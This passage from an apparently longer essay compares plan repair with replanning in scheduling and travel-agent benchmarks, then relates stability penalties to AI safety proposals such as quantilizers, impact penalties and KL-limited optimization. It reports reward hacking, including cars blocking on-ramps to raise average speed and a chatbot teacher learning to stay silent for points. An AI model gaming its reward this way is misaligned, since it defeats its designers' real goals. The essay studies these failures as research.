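In the model, Tewari assumes that repair changes a plan much less than replanning does. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues ran the classic test of this assumption in *Plan stability* (2006). They modified LPG, a planning program that improves plans by local search, to adapt an existing plan to new circumstances, and compared this with planning from scratch. Repair preserved more of the plan and could also be faster.

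Tewari found that replanning kept only 15 to 20 percent of the original plan in some cases. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem, which makes sense if the work of repair depends on the damaged part while replanning depends on the whole plan.

A repaired plan can be better than one made from scratch. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) tested a planner that retrieves an old plan from a library and adapts it, for example after some equipment becomes unavailable. The adapted routes stayed very close to the old ones, while two programs that planned from scratch produced very different routes. On the most complex problems, the adapted plans could also be better. Tewari's Δ can never be negative because it compares the repair with the best possible new plan. But real planners rarely find the best plan for a hard problem, and an old plan can be a good starting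 point for the search.

### Cancelled flights and closed hotels

The benchmark in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to AI travel agents. It takes itineraries that a traveller has already accepted and makes flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. In 500 cases there is one disruption. In 125 of these no valid trip is possible, and the correct answer is to recognize that. Another 200 cases, all solvable, have two or three simultaneous disruptions.

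They tested three methods:

- *Full replanning.* A language model reads the traveller's request, and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one.
- *Hierarchical repair.* A program that uses no language model splits the trip into tasks and subtasks. It replaces the part that failed, and widens the repair to a larger task only if that doesn't work.
- *Direct editing.* A language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary.

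The next table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most successful of the three language models for full replanning. An edit is a change to one commitment, such as a hotel booking. The figures for edits and kept content include only successful revisions.

| Method | One disruption: success | Edits | Content kept | Several disruptions: success | Edits | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
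| Full replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Direct editing | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

With one disruption, full replanning solved only one more case than hierarchical repair but made more than six times as many edits. Most of those edits were unnecessary. The solver gave no preference to the original hotel over others that also met the request, so even a tiny penalty for changes would probably have kept much more of the trip.

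When several things went wrong at once, full replanning succeeded on 186 trips and hierarchical repair on 178. The whole difference came from trips that lost a flight and an attraction (44 to 41) or a flight, a hotel and an attraction (46 to 41). Tewari sees this as a sign that deeper damage favours replanning, as the model predicts, but the evidence is weak. Both methods succeeded on 167 trips, replanning alone on 19 and repair alone on 11. If they were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 about one time in five. Hierarchical repair also ran out of time on 12 trips, so a limit longer than five minutes might have closed the gap. With either of the other two language models, full replanning did worse than hierarchical repair.

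Judging by Yuan and colleagues' counts, it also seems better to try hierarchical repair first and replan only if it fails than to always repair or always replan. An agent that did this would have solved 197 of the 200 trips with several disruptions and 373 of the 375 solvable trips with one disruption, and most travellers would have kept nearly all of their bookings.

Working out a repair can take more or less computation than making a new plan. For single disruptions, hierarchical repair took about two seconds on average and full replanning about five. But direct editing with Gemini used 17 times as many tokens as full replanning to make about one edit per trip.

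The benchmark can't measure how much quality a plan loses by staying stable, because it checks only whether a trip meets the traveller's requirements. A repaired trip might still pass with an inconvenient flight that a careful replanner would have dropped. The disruptions are also synthetic, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the methods differ in other ways besides how much of the trip they rework.

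### Changing the world less

Sometimes the current state is worth keeping even when there is no old plan to protect. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a truck that starts at C and must take one package from C to A and another from B to C. Two plans are equally short, but one leaves the truck at A and the other returns it to C, where it may be useful for tomorrow's plan.

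They define a plan's *disruption* as the number of facts that differ between the state before the plan and the state after it. This is a different quantity from plan stability, which compares two plans. Each object that ends up somewhere else counts twice, because one fact stops being true and another becomes true. The plan that returns the truck moves two packages and has a disruption of 4. The other plan has a disruption of 6. The planner then minimizes

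cost + ω · disruption

where ω is the price of one changed fact. The idea is close to the impact penalties that AI safety researchers have proposed against side effects.

Pozanco and colleagues implemented this in two ways. The exact method checks every fact after the plan reaches its goal. The approximate method adds a penalty to each action as it happens, so it overcounts if a later action undoes an earlier change. On 1,847 standard planning problems, an ordinary planner that minimized only cost solved 948. With ω set to 1, the approximate method solved 893 and the exact method solved 123.

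In most of the solved problems, the planner found no plan less disruptive than the cheapest one. With ω at 0.001, where disruption only broke ties, the exact method found a less disruptive plan at no extra cost in 10 percent of cases. With ω at 1,000, where avoiding disruption came first, the share rose to 37 percent. So in roughly a quarter of the problems, reducing disruption required a more expensive plan. The exact method solved mainly small problems, and larger ones may offer more choice.

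The added cost per change avoided can rise as a plan becomes less disruptive, as one satellite-scheduling problem shows. The ordinary plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 facts, while the least disruptive plan had a cost of 12 and changed 3. Avoiding five changes therefore raised the cost by a third, or 0.6 per change on average. But another plan reduced the disruption at no extra cost, so at least one of the five changes could be avoided without raising the cost, and avoiding the others added at least 0.75 each on average. A planner who values avoiding a change at 0.65 would accept the least disruptive plan if it were the only alternative to the ordinary one, but should prefer the plan with no extra cost if it is available. The same applies to Tewari's choice between repair and replanning, because an optimizer with a change penalty can find plans between the two. The planner should compare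 each plan with its nearest alternatives.

### What is one change worth?

Logs and the paired audits described earlier can supply most of the quantities in the formula. Tewari recommends setting the stability price to reflect the actual costs of coordination, but gives no method for measuring them.

A planner could start by adding up the costs that are easy to see. For a shop that changes a posted shift, these include any predictability pay, the manager's time on the phone and the expected loss from slower work. The total depends on how much notice workers get. Among the restaurant servers, only same-day changes reduced the average bill, so a single price for every change would be too low for today's shifts or too high for next week's.

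A field trial could capture costs that are harder to list. Each week, the shop would choose at random whether to re-optimize its roster fully or keep it stable. It would then compare actual results rather than the optimizer's scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that the re-optimized rosters are predicted to cost 2 percent less than stable ones but turn out only 0.5 percent cheaper, and that they change 30 more shifts a week. If a week normally costs $20,000, the 1.5 percent shortfall is $300, or $10 per changed shift.

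Some of that $300 might have nothing to do with the changes, because re-optimized rosters also fall short when the forecasts behind them are wrong. To separate the two effects, the shop would need to compare rosters with about the same score but different numbers of changes. An optimizer could often supply these, since near-ties are common. This trial would still miss effects that take months to appear, such as lost trust or experienced staff quitting.

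### What an organization's choices reveal

Another approach is to infer the price from the plans that organizations choose. If a manager picks a stabler plan over a cheaper one, then avoiding a change must be worth at least

(cost of chosen plan − cost of rejected plan) / (number of changes avoided)

This is only a lower bound. In the submarine example, assuming both plans met the same requests, the stabler berthing plan scored 32 points lower but avoided 38 changes. An officer who prefers it values each avoided change at 0.84 points or more, about a twelfth of the penalty for physically moving a submarine. The officer would make the same choice if each avoided change were worth 5 or 50 points.

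For the Coast Guard, the lower bound on the value of an avoided change is uncertain. The stabler schedule avoided 41 major changes and probably added at most about 17 transit hours, 3 percent of the total. If it added the full 17 hours, schedulers who preferred it valued an avoided change at 25 minutes of transit or more. If it added none, we can infer only that they didn't mind having fewer changes. Small losses in the published cases therefore don't show that organizations put a low value on stability, because they may have been willing to accept much larger ones and never had to.

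To find an upper bound, we need to see a manager turn down a plan that is stabler still. The menus of recovery plans that Abdellaoui and colleagues computed for log trucks could provide this. Suppose a dispatcher sees these three plans, again with invented figures:

| Plan | Changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $10,600 |
| B | 30 | $10,200 |
| C | 80 | $10,000 |

Suppose a dispatcher is choosing among three plans. Plan B costs $200 more than plan C but avoids 50 changes, and plan A costs another $400 but avoids 20 more. A dispatcher who picks B is willing to pay at least $4 to avoid a change, but no more than $20. If a similar choice the following week gives a range of $9 to $35, the two choices together narrow the range to between $9 and $20. Picking A would show only that the dispatcher is willing to pay $20 or more.

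These inferences hold only if the manager knows what the alternatives cost and believes the figures. If the dispatcher expects only half of the predicted savings, the first range falls from $4–$20 to $2–$10. A dispatcher who seems to value stability highly may instead distrust the optimizer.

A planner who would be blamed for a failed change, but get no credit for a saving, will also keep the old plan more often than the company should want. Some managers keep an old commitment without knowing what it costs. The manufacturer that DeJans described kept an expensive minimum purchase volume for three years. Anyone who inferred a price for stability from those years would have got an enormous figure, but the manager dropped the rule on learning what it cost.

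## What do these losses show about tolerance for mild optimization?

A manager who keeps last week's roster accepts a worse score because changing the roster burdens people. Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to accept worse scores too, because they expect any score to leave out things that matter. If organizations already give up a percent or two of the score for stability, they might accept a similar loss for safety.

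### Why stop short of the best score?

Designers rarely have a formula for exactly what they want, so they give an optimizer a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but a program that maximizes average speed learns to block the highway's on-ramps with the self-driving cars. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

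Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. According to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), it has occurred in both simulated and deployed systems. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical case from Jessica Taylor's work in which a program is told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

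A flawed proxy often does little harm under weak optimization, because a weak optimizer considers only ordinary plans, where the proxy works. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. The mildest affects every dispatcher. If estimated driving times are off by a few minutes in either direction, the plan with the lowest estimated total will tend to be one whose times are underestimated. In the most severe, adversaries manipulate the proxy, and this is hard to observe while optimization is still weak.

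Better proxies can reduce the problem, but only up to a point. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that nobody can rule out reward hacking without restricting the available policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) or controlling the optimization. Mild optimization is a way of controlling the optimization.

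### Satisficing, quantilizers and impact penalties

*Satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term, means accepting any option that is good enough. If the delivery firm accepts anything up to 31 hours after the roadworks, three of its six plans qualify. But the rule does not determine which one to choose. A program that searches for the best plan and then checks it against the threshold is satisficing, yet it is still optimizing fully. *Aspiration Based Non Maximizing AI Agent Designs* argues that safety research should put much more effort into agents that do not maximize an objective at all.

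Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) picks at random from the better plans. It needs a fraction q and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source would choose each plan. The program ranks the plans by score, keeps the best ones until their combined base probability reaches q, and draws one of them in proportion to its base probability. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas a thorough search using the wrong criterion might select the rotten one.

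Because the program keeps a share q of the base distribution and scales it up to 1, no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

Suppose the full reshuffle, the plan with the least driving time, sends two vans to the same narrow loading bay at once. This wastes six hours that the table of driving times leaves out. A dispatcher who chose among the six plans at random would lose one hour on average. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 picks the reshuffle one time in three and loses two hours on average, exactly the limit, which the firm can calculate without knowing about the loading bay. An optimizer picks the reshuffle every time and loses six hours.

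The quantilizer also has the best expected score of any method with this guarantee. If the hidden cost could be in any plan, the guarantee requires that no plan become more than 1/q times as likely. A program then maximizes its expected score by putting as much probability as this limit allows on the top-scoring plans, as the quantilizer does.

*Impact penalties* lower an optimizer's score for side effects without limiting how hard it optimizes. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with what it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. Victoria Krakovna and co-authors penalize actions that make reachable states unreachable, such as breaking a vase. Alexander Turner and co-authors penalize changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The planner by Pozanco and colleagues rests on a similar assumption, that changes the goal does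 not mention are unwanted and result from an incomplete objective.

### Mild but unstable, stable but not mild

The next table applies these methods to the three drivers after the roadworks. The satisficer accepts any plan of up to 31 hours. Both quantilizers use q = 1/2, but one treats all six plans as equally likely, while the other assumes a dispatcher who chooses the old plan 90 percent of the time and each of the others 2 percent.

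| Method | Expected hours | Loss | Drivers who move, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimization | 30.60 | – | 3 |
| Satisficing | 30.60 to 31.00 | 0 to 1.3% | 0 to 3 |
| Quantilizer, all plans equally likely | 30.77 | 0.5% | 1.67 |
| Quantilizer, dispatcher's habits | 30.97 | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| Impact penalty on where vans end the day | 30.60 | 0 | 3 |
| Change penalty, λ = 0.12 | 30.70 | 0.3% | 2 |
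| Change penalty, λ = 0.20 | 31.00 | 1.3% | 0 |

The first quantilizer chooses among the three cheapest plans, with totals of 30.6, 30.7 and 31 hours. It is mild but not stable. If the firm ran it every morning, it would move an average of 1.56 drivers a day even if no driving time ever changed, because the draw would usually differ from the day before. (The firm could avoid this by keeping one draw until the data change.)

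A change penalty has the opposite fault. With λ at 0.12 it moves only two drivers, but it picks the swap every time. If the swap had the loading bay problem instead of the reshuffle, the firm would lose the full six hours. A penalty or a deviation bound shrinks the region the optimizer searches, but the optimizer still optimizes just as hard within that region. If a firm with 500 drivers allows ten changes, it will get the ten that look best, and these are likely to include the ones whose savings the data overstate most.

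The impact penalty does not help with stability here either. All three vans deliver the same parcels and return to the same depot under every plan, so a penalty on where they end the day is the same for all of the plans.

The second quantilizer is both mild and stable, because its base distribution strongly favours the old plan. The two better plans take up 4 of the quantilizer's 50 percentage points, and the old plan, which has more than enough probability to fill the rest, gets the other 46. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula for dividing up the probability at this threshold. If q falls to 0.04, the old plan is never chosen and an average of 2.5 drivers move. The hidden cost can then be up to 25 times what the dispatcher's habits would lead to.

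The first quantilizer loses half a percent only because the example is tiny. With ten drivers there are millions of plans, and the better half includes many barely better than average. A quantilizer for a real factory would therefore need either a much smaller q, which weakens the guarantee, or a base distribution that already concentrates on good plans. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the idea, calls it "more of a theoretical tool" than a design anyone could build.

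### Does staying near a trusted policy prevent exploitation?

Two ways to use a trusted source are a base distribution and a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. Companies that train chatbots have used such penalties for years, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true objective have a correlation of r in the situations that a *base policy* normally encounters. They prove that

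true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where each gain is relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It is zero if they match, and grows quickly if the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely went. With r at 0.8 and χ² at 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. If the optimizer pushes the proxy gain up to 1 but χ² rises to 4, the lower bound is −0.25, and the true result may be worse than the base policy's. The bound says nothing about a policy that enters situations the base policy never meets.

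The next table shows the true scores of four policies in each of the five environments used to test the method. Higher is better. The third column gives the scores when a program maximized the flawed proxy without restriction, and the fourth gives the scores when a χ² penalty was added.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, kept near base policy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
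| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, optimization without the penalty did worse than the base policy, and optimization with the penalty did better. The penalized policy achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true objective in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task.

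The outcome depends heavily on how the program measures closeness. The usual penalty for chatbots compares the probabilities of individual actions. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close by that measure, but the simulated patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy in either the insulin or the pandemic task. A planner who counts changed assignments could make the same mistake, since a few small changes can leave a factory in a state it has never been in.

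The table probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. It shows the best result over several penalty strengths, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that choosing the best strength required the true objective, which designers don't have. The paper also found that the original program still entered situations the base policy had never met, because it had not learned to recognize them well enough. More training on recognizing them reduced the problem.

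The paper's own method trains against the worst true objective that fits the known correlation. It did better than the original in the worst case and remained competitive on the true score. It still needs a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose one in advance. The value that worked best ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

Another difficulty is that the base policy often only imitates people whom designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out behaviour that those people would never display, especially if the behaviour is simple. An optimizer can find that behaviour and make it the norm while staying close to the imitator.

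In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned points when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A limit on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, kept the teacher near the original model. With a limit of 20 units for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned half marks. With a limit of 10, it did much the same, but less reliably. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 20-unit teacher in 89 percent of cases and to the 10-unit teacher in 85 percent.

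A limit of 10 is loose enough to let a model always do something that the original model would do once in 22,000 conversations. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 uses at most 0.7. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher kept answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations the model was trained on. Their mathematical result concerns an idealized imitator that no one could build, and the experiment confirms only part of the reasoning.

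Cohen and colleagues also prove a result that matches how the change penalty behaves. If the limit is on the total probability that the optimizer may move away from the trusted policy, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the objective, even if the base policy is the trusted one itself. For example, if the dispatcher always keeps the old plan and the optimizer may move 10 percent of the probability, all 10 percent goes to the reshuffle. A limit on KL divergence is safer in this respect, because anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

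One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person would give it. The imitator asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

Other work from 2026 looks for protection that restricts the policy less. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty keeps the proxy accurate but limits how much a policy can learn. Its method instead steers training towards regions where the proxy should stay accurate. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* filters individual training updates and needs no safe base policy. In its tests, methods like that of Laidlaw and colleagues often could not both avoid exploitation and learn the best policy.

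Staying near a baseline can therefore keep a flawed objective from doing much harm, but only if the baseline is trustworthy, the distance measure reflects the consequences of each change, and the limit on distance is tight enough. A tight limit can also rule out most of the possible gain, so it matters how much of that gain users would give up.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee needs a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which states the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which proves either that the system meets the specification or that its probability of failing is below some limit. For the delivery firm, the world model would predict driving times and traffic. The specification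 might set a maximum shift length and ban heavy vans from weak bridges, and the verifier would check every plan against both.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model and the specification are. If the world model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that passes the check is guaranteed only a 37 percent chance of meeting its specification over 1,000 steps. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) adds that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the evaluation of plans.

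The question of mild optimization arises in the specification. If it bans heavy vans from two weak bridges but omits a third, an optimizer looking for the fastest permitted plan may well choose the third. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be very accurate when a system has strong optimization or planning abilities. They also exclude specifications that a system could keep satisfying better without limit, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". For example, a system told to "finish by five o'clock" has no reason to search for unusual plans once it has one that meets the deadline, while a system told to "finish as early as possible" always has a reason to keep searching.

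They want such systems to remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees, and an AI that settles for less than the best result might not be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization would significantly reduce performance, because the limit affects everything an agent does, and concludes that the benefit would not justify the loss. It considers it more promising to train agents to optimize only over short periods, using human approval in place of long-term results. Kellogg made a similar choice when it shortened its optimizer's planning horizon.

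### The argument from accepted losses

The scheduling record seems to count against that pessimism. Organizations with strong reasons to save money have tightly restricted their optimizers for decades. In the simulated factories, a small penalty on changes worsened results by around 1 percent. Planners at the manufacturer DeJans described gave up 0.3 percent of margin for a plan they believed in, and the Coast Guard's schedulers were content with schedules guaranteed only to be within 10 percent of the best.

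These organizations also had a reason that a safety researcher would recognize: their objectives left out promises to allies, the time it takes to check a plan, and difficult changeovers. They kept the optimizer near a plan that people already knew to be acceptable instead of waiting for someone to add all of this to the model. It seems plausible that managers who do this to avoid complaints would also do it to avoid a catastrophe.

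The argument holds only if the organizations accepted a real loss and their reasons for accepting it also apply to mild optimization.

### Was there a real loss?

If wrong turns on unfamiliar streets would cancel out the savings from new routes, the delivery firm loses nothing by keeping the old plan. It is then maximizing a better objective than the one in its software, so its choice isn't evidence that it would accept a worse result.

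The firm may not have been able to write that objective down. A penalty on all changes is a crude guard against costs that nobody has listed, and so is mild optimization. The comparison is fair but limited, because the planners knew that their unlisted costs came from changing the plan. Safety researchers worry about hidden costs that could be anywhere, including in plans that change very little.

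The Coast Guard's tolerance for a 10 percent optimality gap is better evidence, because it saved computing time and had nothing to do with avoiding changes. But the gap is only an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss may have been close to zero.

Selection is a further problem, because modelers write articles about projects that worked. A company that found it was losing 20 percent by keeping its plans stable would probably have dropped the rule and published nothing. Most of the small percentages also come from simulations, where no manager had to accept the loss. Selection can distort the size of the losses, but not the fact that organizations accept some. A manager who accepts a 1 percent loss might also have accepted 5 percent, but some managers accept a loss only until they learn its size, as DeJans saw.

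Even an undistorted record would be weak evidence about mild AI, because the losses are small for a reason that may not carry over. A factory loses little by keeping its plan after a breakdown if that plan was already nearly optimal. In the pandemic simulation, by contrast, the possible improvement was large, and staying near the base policy gave up 89 percent of it. An AI system that could do a job far better than people do would lose far more than the factory by staying close to what people do.

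### Is the old plan a safe place to stay?

Keeping close to a plan protects people only if the plan is safe. Schedulers usually have good reason to believe it is. For example, the captains had reviewed the Coast Guard's schedule, and crews had carried out much the same schedule before. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from for an AI system, and there may be no good answer for tasks that people have never done. A disruption can also make a good plan bad. In the Navy's exercise, keeping the old dates gave up almost half of the remaining value.

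A quantilizer relaxes this requirement, because the base distribution has to be safe only on average. Guaranteed safe AI could also help, since a verifier could check the old plan against the new conditions before anyone relied on it. Neither helps if the base distribution often includes the danger or the specification omits it.

A series of small schedule revisions can also add up to a large change, as repeated mild optimization can. If a quantilizer with q = 1/2 chooses separately on each of ten days, a harm that needs one particular choice every day can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base distribution.

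This objection can be answered well, at least in principle, by setting one limit for the whole period and measuring changes against a fixed plan. Cohen and colleagues recommend the same for chatbots, after finding that empty replies did not become less frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit. Under the looser limit, they became more frequent as conversations grew longer. But a fixed plan goes out of date. After a year of new customers and drivers, the firm will have to approve a new baseline, and the people who approve it need to look at the total change, not only the latest step.

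### Predictability or distrust?

Most organizations in the record wanted predictability. Submarine crews wanted to know where they would berth, and Gap's employees wanted to know when they would work. They would have wanted this even if the optimizer's objective had been perfect.

People's motives for limiting changes to a plan matter for safety because they determine what people will tolerate, even though the limit restrains an optimizer whatever the motive. Someone who wants predictability will not welcome a quantilizer that draws a different plan every morning, even though its average loss is smaller than that of keeping the old plan. A company that values stability has no objection to an optimizer that exploits every error in the data, as long as it moves few people.

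The record shows some distrust of the objective. The closest match to mild optimization is the case of DeJans's planners, who rejected an optimal plan although they had no old plan to protect. But they could see what was wrong with the optimal plan and so could choose a good alternative, whereas quantilizers are for cases in which nobody can see what is wrong.

### When machines carry out the plan

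Much of the disruption from changing a plan comes from people having to learn a new route or find a babysitter. If the delivery firm replaced its drivers with driverless vans, it would have little reason to keep the old plan and would switch to gain the 0.4 hours, as Tewari's model predicts when replanning is free.

Swiss International Air Lines may already be an example of this, since its overnight optimizer can reassign aircraft but cannot change flight times. If that is typical, tolerance for lower scores will shrink as machines take over the work, which is when safety researchers most want that tolerance.

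Some of the tolerance would survive. Suppliers, customers and regulators will still rely on published plans, and machines have switching costs, as the smartphone-case factory's moulds show. People who approve plans will still prefer ones they can check. But these reasons apply only to changes that outsiders can see or that cost money. They don't give a company a reason to hold back an optimizer whose changes are free and invisible to outsiders. A safety researcher who wants mild optimization in those cases would have to argue for it on safety grounds, and might need a regulator or an insurer to make the company listen.
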